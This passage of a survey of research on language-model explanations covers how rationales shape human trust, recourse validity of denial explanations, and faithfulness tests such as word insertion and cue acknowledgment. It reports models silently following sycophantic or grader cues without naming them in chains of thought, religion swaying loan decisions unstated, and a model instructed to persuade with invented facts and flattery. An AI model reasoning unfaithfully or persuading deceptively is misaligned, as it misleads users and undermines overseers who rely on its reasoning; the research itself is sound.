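People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Overall, the explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the Wikipedia passages did (73%). People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and speed would therefore prefer the explanation and miss the harm done by wrong ones.

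Showing arguments for both sides reduced that harm, but it made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT's argument against it gave the correct rank, fifth, but its argument in favour simply repeated that Torre was third.

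The choice between one-sided and two-sided explanations depends on how often the model is right. If p is the model's accuracy, the two curves for the reader's accuracy are:

One-sided: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

Two-sided: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

One-sided and two-sided explanations give readers the same average at p = 0.6. Above that, one-sided explanations give the higher average, and ChatGPT's were right 78% of the time. Two-sided explanations may still be better if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

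### Do explanations make people too trusting?

Later studies confirmed that explanations make people more willing to accept an answer, but not all of them found that this makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with real AI tools so they could vary whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources.

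In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their 125 participants had finished high school but would struggle to solve such problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were right, of which four were, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Depending on their group, participants saw the answer alone or with additional text, such as the model's full chain of thought.

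In both studies, the useful comparison is between the change in agreement with right answers and the change in agreement with wrong ones.

| Study | What the researchers added | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | One-sided explanation | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
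| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |

One-sided explanations increased agreement with wrong answers in both studies, but they increased agreement with right answers more. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

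Suppose an explanation raises agreement with right answers by A points and agreement with wrong answers by B points. On yes/no questions, it changes the reader's average accuracy by:

pA − (1 − p)B

In the experiment with Theta, explanations increased readers' agreement with the model by 11.0 points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Because the model was right half the time, this amounts to a gain of 3.2 points in readers' accuracy. If the same effects held for a model that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be 9.4 points. Kim and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two increases, but even if the increases were equal, an explanation would help on average whenever the model was right more than half the time.

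Overtrust can do harm even when explanations raise average accuracy. An explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to defer to a model that is usually right, without teaching them when to doubt it. They may also stop looking for problems. Without an explanation or sources, people said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question about 71.4% of the right answers and 65.3% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%.

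The figures from Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. People who saw the chain of thought accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone, and were more accurate overall (60.4% compared with 53.8%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups. The largest difference from the answer-only group was 7.3 points.

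The same participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet DeepSeek R1 had produced the chains of thought while working out its answers, whereas another model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. A reader's feeling of understanding the model is therefore poor evidence that a rationale is faithful.

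### What helps readers catch mistakes

Some explanations contain contradictions that can help readers notice a wrong answer. In the Theta experiment, one response named skin as having a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this than when there was no explanation. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that when people correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself.

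Kim and colleagues' evidence comes from only three contradictory explanations, which were short and easy to check. A contradiction spread across several pages would be much harder to notice. Models that contradict themselves less will also give readers fewer of these warnings, even if some of their answers are still wrong.

Readers may also take flawed logic as a warning. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people true and false verdicts on headlines and trivia, some with explanations by GPT-3. False verdicts were more persuasive with explanations than without, but people found the explanations less credible when the verdict didn't follow from them. But at least one of the study's labels is wrong. The paper's example of a deceptive explanation is that an aircraft's black box is bright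 orange to make it more visible after a crash, which is true.

Sources did better than explanations in the Theta experiment, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones. People clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, removing most of the sources' benefit on those answers. A persuasive explanation may give readers less reason to check the evidence.

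In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations. They gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. GPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Every student saw its answers, and one group of 20 also read its explanations.

Students who saw only GPT-5's answers were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also read its explanations. Agreement with GPT-5's right answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%. On the questions GPT-5 got wrong, the share of students who rejected its answer and found the right one rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Students who read explanations written by experts were right 55.5% of the time, less often than those who read GPT-5's.

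The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people find the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, either text or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the model's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

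Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can use a written explanation more easily when the problem is also written. A reader can compare a claim about an LSAT passage with the passage itself, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The experiments also used different models, with the written puzzle explanations coming from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The LSAT experiment included only four wrong answers, so its result may depend on whether the explanations for those four had visible flaws.

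The layout of a rationale may also affect how much it helps the reader. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) had 125 people look for errors in models' solutions to math problems. They detected 73.5% of errors with an ordinary chain of thought and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the reasoning. This suggests that chains of thought are hard to check partly because people have to read them as a block of text.

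### An adviser that is always wrong

In the studies so far, the models mostly made unintentional mistakes or explained answers that researchers had assigned to them. A deliberately misleading model is a harder test. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers as persuasively as it could and allowed it to invent facts.

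In the experiment closest to this question, 420 students first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each then received advice on five of them. The last of the five was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and GPT-4.5 always argued against that answer. Students changed their answer 42% of the time after a conversation with GPT-4.5, compared with 17% after a message that only named the wrong answer.

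The 25-point difference shows how much damage persuasive reasoning can do, even to a firmly held belief. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a rationale, because in conversation the model could also respond to objections and flatter the student. The researchers found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success.

Experience with the adviser protected the students only if they learned the correct answers along the way. Among students who found out the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21%, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People often ask an AI about things they can't check, so many of them will be like the students who received no feedback.

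An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues tested questions on which students were least confident. Without feedback, the adviser persuaded them about 89% of the time, and true answers had no advantage over false ones. True answers did have an advantage on questions where students began with strong views. Readers seem to need some knowledge of their own before they can judge a model's reasons.

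### A true reason that leaves the family denied

A person whose application has failed uses an explanation for a different purpose, to find out what to change. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of requests that fixed rules had denied. The language model receives the rules, the request and the outcome, then explains the denial. Its rationale isn't a self-explanation, because the model didn't make the decision.

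In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a home that is suitable to live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. The explanation is true, but it leaves out the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will still be denied because of the home.

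This explanation lacks recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. Keeping the request the same rules out trivial solutions, such as counting a student who was denied one kind of financial aid as helped because an application for another kind would succeed.

To state this formally, let x be the denied request and D the rule system, which returns ALLOW or DENY. Let C be the set of facts the explanation cites and G the set of facts that define what the person is asking for. The cited facts that the person may change are Δ = C ∖ G, meaning everything in C that is not in G. Then:

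RV = 1 if some y that differs from x only in Δ has D(y) = ALLOW, and RV = 0 otherwise

For the housing explanation, Δ contains only the family's assets. No value of the assets leads to approval while the family still owns the home, so RV is 0.

### When one reason is enough

It is possible to work out from the rules alone when a true reason will fail. Define a reason as a smallest possible set of facts that, together with the request itself, guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. If R is the collection of all such reasons, then:

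RV = 1 if and only if Δ ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every reason S in R

The explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. A set of facts that does this is called a hitting set. The condition assumes that the request alone does not force a denial, because if it did, no explanation could give recourse.

If the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons for denial, changing the cited facts leaves that reason intact, and the rules deny the request again. If the explanation cites something from every reason, the remaining facts don't contain a complete reason. They can't guarantee a denial by themselves, so some change to the cited facts must succeed.

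The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}. Citing the assets gives a fact from only one of them, so the rationale needs both facts to include one from each. A single fact can be enough when all the reasons share it. In a set of access rules modelled on the software platform GitHub, for example, the reasons for a denial shared a fact about the user's role.

Such overlap was rare. Arunkumar tested seven rule systems, four for access to computer resources and three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid). In every system except GitHub's, at least 95% of denials with several reasons had no single reason that would give recourse. These percentages give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they don't measure how often real applicants face several reasons at once.

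### Checking the reasons or checking the outcome

The study collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A separate model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. When a person listed the cited facts instead, for a sample of 200 explanations, the program's verdict was the same 95% of the time.

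Arunkumar then tested whether other ways of scoring explanations would identify the ones that gave recourse. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation with recourse scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table covers denials with several reasons.

| Question about the explanation | Who or what answered it | AUROC |
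|---|---|---|
| Does it disclose a reason that the rules applied? | Exact calculation | 0.49 |
| Are its reasons true? | Three AI judges | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Would changing exactly the facts it names get the request allowed? | GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 |
| Would changing exactly the facts it names get the request allowed? | Gemma-4-31B | 0.92 |
| Would changing exactly the facts it names get the request allowed? | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.67 |

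The exact calculation was correct, but it failed because it measures whether an explanation cites a true reason for the denial, which isn't always enough to help the applicant. The same check reached 0.93 for small open models on denials with only one reason, because citing that reason gives the applicant what they need. When a denial has several separate reasons, the check gives full credit even to the explanation that left the family without housing.

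The AI judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for the truth of their reasons, so this rating hardly distinguished between explanations. Asking them about the outcome worked much better, but only with a capable judge. The same question would give a much weaker signal with Qwen3.8-27B, and a developer would need some cases with known outcomes to discover this.

General quality ratings also did well at first. GPT-6 Luna's quality scores reached 0.95 when it gave them right after answering the question about the outcome. On a subset of 700 explanations, the figure fell from 0.94 to 0.89 when the judge rated quality in a separate call, so the outcome question had evidently influenced the rating.

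### Getting models to name every reason

The five leading models gave recourse in 92–99% of denials that had several reasons, compared with 23–70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their results from 40–77% to 89–99%.

Denials with four or more reasons remained difficult. On these, the leading models averaged 84%, and small open models gave recourse only 43% of the time even when the prompt asked for every rule. A longer list gives a model more chances to leave something out, and omitting one separate reason makes the explanation fail.

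Asking models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference for the three small models tested. Asking for every rule that caused the denial worked better, raising recourse validity by 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations became longer, and those from most small models included more facts irrelevant to the denial. These drawbacks are acceptable for a family that would otherwise lose months on a second application, but the added length conflicts with raters' requests for concise explanations.

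### When the advice still fails

Recourse validity is an upper bound on how often advice works, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would succeed, even one it never suggests. An explanation that mentions both the family's assets and its home but recommends only reducing the assets would pass. So would one that cited every changeable fact in the application without saying which ones mattered.

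Arunkumar measured how often the advice worked by making the proposed changes exactly as written and running the rules again. When the prompt asked three small models what the person should change, 25% to 34% of their explanations had recourse validity, but the advice worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. Among 13 models that wrote directly to the applicant, 37% to 95% of the explanations had recourse validity, depending on the model, while the advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases.

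Some applicants can't change the facts that count against them, such as their citizenship. When the study treated such facts as fixed, applicants in the three benefit systems had no way to remedy between 45% and 86% of the denials that had several reasons. The most helpful explanation in those cases would be that no change can make the application succeed. The study did not measure whether models explained this.

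The method also needs rules that a program can run on every altered request. Even for benefits, the study had to simplify the regulations, for example by modelling food assistance only for people who live alone. The method would be much harder to apply to a hiring panel's decision or a doctor's judgement, where nobody can list all the sufficient reasons in advance. No real applicants took part, so it is unknown whether people would understand the explanations well enough to act on them.

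## Does the rationale mention what changed the answer?

When written rules decide a case, a program can calculate which facts mattered. A language model's answer comes with no such rules, so researchers find out what mattered by changing the input. If adding a word changes the answer, they can check whether the model's rationale mentions that word.

### Inserting a word

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate the test with a question about someone called Jordan:

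1. The model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to say why. It chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit" and explains that staying late is generous.
2. The researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late.
3. They give the model the new version. Suppose it now chooses "to take credit".
4. They check whether the new rationale mentions "secretly".

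A faithful rationale might mention that Jordan hid the work, which fits a plan to take credit for it. A rationale that still describes a generous colleague fails the test. Cheah and colleagues turn off random sampling, so the answer shouldn't change by chance.

The two versions differ by one word, so that word must have led to the new answer in some way. We can conclude this without knowing why the model first chose "to be helpful".

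Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained small T5 models to answer questions and explain the answers, and trained another T5 model to write insertions that would change those answers. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second describes "a tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the model's label from "neutral" to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

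Among questions where an insertion changed the answer, Atanasova and colleagues found an explanation that left out the inserted text in 41% to 60% of cases on e-SNLI and 75% to 88% on CoS-E, depending on the model and the kind of insertion. These rates also depend partly on how many insertions the researchers tried. They tried 16 of each kind per question, and more would probably have exposed more omissions.

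### From omissions to correlation

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two flaws in this test. A model could pass it by repeating the whole question as its rationale. The test also counts only changed answers, so it treats a shift in an option's probability from 49% to 51% as important but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), measures the size of each insertion's influence. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each option before and after the insertion, the influence is:

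½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a teacher warns students about their behavior in a museum. Qwen2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 100% for the claim that the teacher wanted the class to enjoy the trip. Adding the word "exultantly" to the claim lowered "neutral" to 2.8% and raised "contradiction" to 97.2%. The word's influence is therefore ½ × (0.972 + 0.972), or about 0.97.

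CCT is the Pearson correlation, over many insertions, between this influence and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. It can rank datasets in the opposite order from an omission count. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations omitted influential words less often on ECQA (24.1%) than on e-SNLI (29.3%), but its CCT was only 0.083 on ECQA, against 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations repeated much of the question, so they tended to include the inserted word whether or not it affected the answer.

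CCT requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't always make available. In 2025 Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version, Phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed and whether the rationale mentions the word. Here is an invented set of 100 insertions:

| | Rationale mentions the word | Rationale omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
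| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Phi-CCT multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(15 × 70 − 5 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) = 1,000 ÷ 1,732 = 0.58

Now suppose the model mentions nine out of ten inserted words, whether or not they changed the answer. The top row becomes 18 and 2, and the bottom row 72 and 8. The omission rate improves from 25% to 10%, but the top of the formula is 18 × 8 − 2 × 72 = 0, so a mention no longer indicates that the word mattered.

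If the model mentions every inserted word or never mentions any, one of the column totals is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Researchers score both cases as zero, because whether the model mentions a word then gives no information about that word's influence.

Across the settings Siegel and colleagues tested, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the omission count accounted for 9%. Phi-CCT therefore loses little by ignoring the probabilities.

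A weakness of both correlations is that they depend on how often insertions change the answer. The model in the table mentions 75% of influential words and 12.5% of the others. On ComVE, a dataset about spotting the sentence that defies common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5 72B's answer. At that rate, a model with the same mention rates as the one in the table would score 0.22 instead of 0.58, because most of the words it mentioned would have made no difference. When influence is this rare, the score favors short explanations, which mention fewer words of any kind.

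Siegel and colleagues therefore also proposed F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rarely words influence the answer. They asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and measured how well mentions separated influential words from the rest. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. However, the tasks tested everyday common sense, where an accurate model rarely bases its answer on something people would disapprove of. The results may not carry over to cases where it does.

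### Cues that point to an answer

Users are more likely to worry that a model will agree with whatever they seem to believe than that an inserted adverb will change its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested this with biasing cues, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the right option was always A. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the method with the value of 3!, which is 1 × 2 × 3. Without a cue, the model works out that the answer is 6. When the user suggests 3, its chain of thought states that 3! = 3 without mentioning the suggestion.

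*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. A cue counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. This happened 10,276 times with the five cues in the table. In each case, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the cue.

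| Cue | What the prompt said | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

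Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 result. But Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the hosted model may have changed, so the higher score doesn't show that the model improved. Such differences make acknowledgment rates hard to compare across studies.

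Final responses mentioned the cue much less often than chains of thought did. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93.0% of the chains of thought and 0.0% of the final responses. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that 55.4% of cases acknowledged the cue only in the chain of thought, while almost none did so only in the response. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation for some of it is that final responses are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but either way, people who read only the response don't learn about the cue.

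### A mention is not an admission

Suppose the model explains its new answer about Jordan by saying, "Jordan stayed late secretly, but what matters is that the report belonged to a colleague." A search for the inserted word would count this as a mention, even though the rationale denies that the word was important.

Young's results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. A second method counted any chain of thought containing a phrase such as "the professor said" as acknowledging the cue, and used AI judges only when it found no such phrase. The acknowledgment rate for the professor cue was 97.3% by this method, but 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The models evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

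Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into their test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a cue to the user's views. The cue was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an AI agent looks up a user's notes.

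The chain of thought passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The researchers combined two rates:

Silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. This is worrying because agents get much of their information from tools, and people supervising them may rely on the chain of thought. However, some silent cases may be coincidences, since an answer can match the user's preference without depending on it. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions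 on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages.

### Is an omission always unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a rationale can leave out a cue that changed the answer and still be faithful. Since every explanation simplifies, a missing cue may show only that the rationale is incomplete.

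To test this, they sampled many rationales for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, that chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. More samples made little difference for any of the three models when the cue was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares beside the right option.

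This is weak support for the rationales that people read, because a user normally sees only one. If each rationale independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of 16 samples would mention it 89% of the time, but the single rationale a user sees would omit it 87% of the time.

Their other experiment separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the cued answer, given question x and chain of thought c. Adding the cue produces a new question x′ and a new chain of thought c′. Then:

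Direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the original question and chain of thought. Adding only the cue raises it to 0.30. Replacing only the chain of thought with the one the model wrote when the cue was present raises it to 0.40. The cue's direct effect is 0.20 and its indirect effect is 0.30.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models, even when the chain of thought never mentioned the professor. The cue therefore affected the answer partly through the written reasoning. But a reader still can't tell from that reasoning why the answer changed. Reasoning that carries the professor's influence without naming the professor is more misleading than reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

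The omission rates in this study are also uncertain, because the AI judge detected only 31% of the acknowledgments that people had found, and 36% of the ones it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other analyses on rationales that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Consistent outputs and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection, that all these tests compare one output with another and so measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and the two could still match. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

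Several tests gave widely different results on the same 11 open models and five tasks, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP instead of edits to the input. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. If "secretly" strongly affected the answer about Jordan but hardly affected the explanation, the score would be lower. Parcalabescu and Frank still call this a measure of self-consistency, though one that is a step closer to the model's workings. It can also miss omissions, because a word can influence an explanation that never mentions that the word mattered.

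The objection weakens a pass as evidence more than it weakens a failure. If adding one word changes the answer and the rationale doesn't mention that word, the reader hasn't been told about something that affected the answer, whatever happened inside the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) similarly treats the chain of thought as an output to monitor, not as a true account of the model's computation.

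Failing this test doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which then decides the answer. They expect this to be rare and think the rationale should mention the insertion anyway. A model may also fail to recognize a cue, in which case Parcalabescu and Frank think nobody should expect the rationale to mention it. Gema and colleagues checked for this by showing 11 of their models the cues alone. Every model identified the user's preference more than 80% of the time, so failure to understand the cues can't explain most of the omissions.

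### Unnatural insertions

Inserting random adverbs often produces sentences that nobody would write, and a model may change its answer because the sentence is odd. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate the insertions for naturalness. Many of the top 20% were still highly unnatural, so in 2025 they kept only the top 5%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead had a GPT model write 20 insertions for each input, with instructions meant to keep them coherent.

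Better wording doesn't fully answer the objection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing one concept at a time can't show whether a rationale captures how several facts combine in a decision.

Omissions also occur in realistic tasks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4 in which religion affected the outcome but never appeared in the reasoning. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one case but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other.

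### Letting the model make the change

Researchers can also ask the model for a counterfactual self-explanation, in which it tries to edit the input just enough to change its own answer. They then give the model the edited text and check whether its answer changes.

For example, a model might label the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive. When asked for a small edit that would make the review negative, it might write "The plot drags, and the acting is poor." If the model labels the edited review negative, the explanation passes.

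*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on film reviews and e-SNLI. Larger models were much better at predicting which edits would change their answers. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The researchers also measured how closely the edits matched human reasoning by calculating the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence for the label. If people had marked only "superb" in the example above, the score would be 50%, because replacing "superb" with "poor" would count and replacing "but" with "and" would not.

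In one condition, the prompt told the model to identify the main reasons for its answer before editing them. The edits became smaller and fell more often on the words people had marked, but they changed the model's answer less often. A developer who chose between the prompts by how well the edits matched those words would therefore have chosen the less faithful explanations.

A successful edit shows that the model found one way to change the answer, but not that the edited words were the main reason for the original answer. A model could also succeed by rewriting the text drastically, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original. They tested only two-way classification, using two model families from 2024.

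### When cues stop working

Insertion and cue tests can reveal omissions only when the answer changes. Mayne and colleagues argue that as models improve, misleading cues will change their answers less often and the tests will become uninformative. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025: "Unfortunately, we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

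A cue that rarely changes the answer leaves few cases to study. If it changes the answer to 1% of 500 questions, researchers have five cases, and each rationale moves the acknowledgment rate by 20 percentage points. Those five questions may also be unusual, perhaps because the model already had low confidence in its answer, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence about the other 495.

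Open-weight models still showed the signal in 2026. Young's cues swayed them an average of 20.2% to 44.6% of the time, depending on the model, and DeepSeek-R1 was among the most easily swayed. Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the leading closed models, where the signal is probably weakest.

Cues to the user's preferences on matters of opinion, like those Gema and colleagues used, may keep changing models' answers after misleading hints about facts have stopped doing so. A capable model can reject a wrong answer to a chemistry question even if told that a professor believes it, but greater ability doesn't settle whether a county should accept refugees. Mayne and colleagues prefer to avoid depending on cues altogether. They use normalized simulatability gain, which measures how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's answers to related, realistic questions.

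## Does the rationale help predict what the model will do next?

A rationale that mentions the right cue explains one answer, but people who rely on a model also need to know how it will treat other cases. Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's rationale for one input can predict the model's answers to related inputs. For example, if a model says it rejected a loan application because the applicant's debts were too high, a reader would expect it to approve a similar applicant with much lower debts, and can check whether it does.

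Because the prediction concerns a different question, label leakage is less of a problem than in ordinary simulatability tests.

Such predictions matter for safety. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but an auditor could use an accurate explanation of it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

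### Follow-up questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-text rationales. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

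The test has three steps:

1. A language model writes follow-up questions that the rationale seems to settle.
2. People decide which answer the rationale implies for each question, or that it implies none.
3. The original model answers the same questions.

The rationale's precision is the share of correct predictions among the questions for which people could infer an answer. Its generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions. For example, a rationale about people not eating meat applies to a wider range of questions than one about Muslims not eating pork.

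On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing the rationale before the answer made no clear difference. When a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a justification that doesn't match the model's behavior.

Precision barely correlated with human ratings of plausibility (0.021), although raters agreed with one another moderately (0.376). Both models are several generations old, but the result suggests that developers who select rationales by how much people like them may not improve precision.

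The researchers' prompts include a worked example about whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The answer is no, and the rationale is that the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A reader who knows that a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram will predict "yes".

But the rationale doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model believes that a bill weighs 2 grams, it will answer "no" by comparing weights, as its rationale described, and the test will still count the prediction as a failure. Mayne and colleagues use this example to argue that such questions mainly test the model's knowledge of the world. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem and told people to use their own knowledge where the rationale didn't cover something, because finding out what the model believed for every question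 would take too long.

Unlike ordinary simulatability, precision also doesn't subtract the accuracy that readers would have without the rationale.

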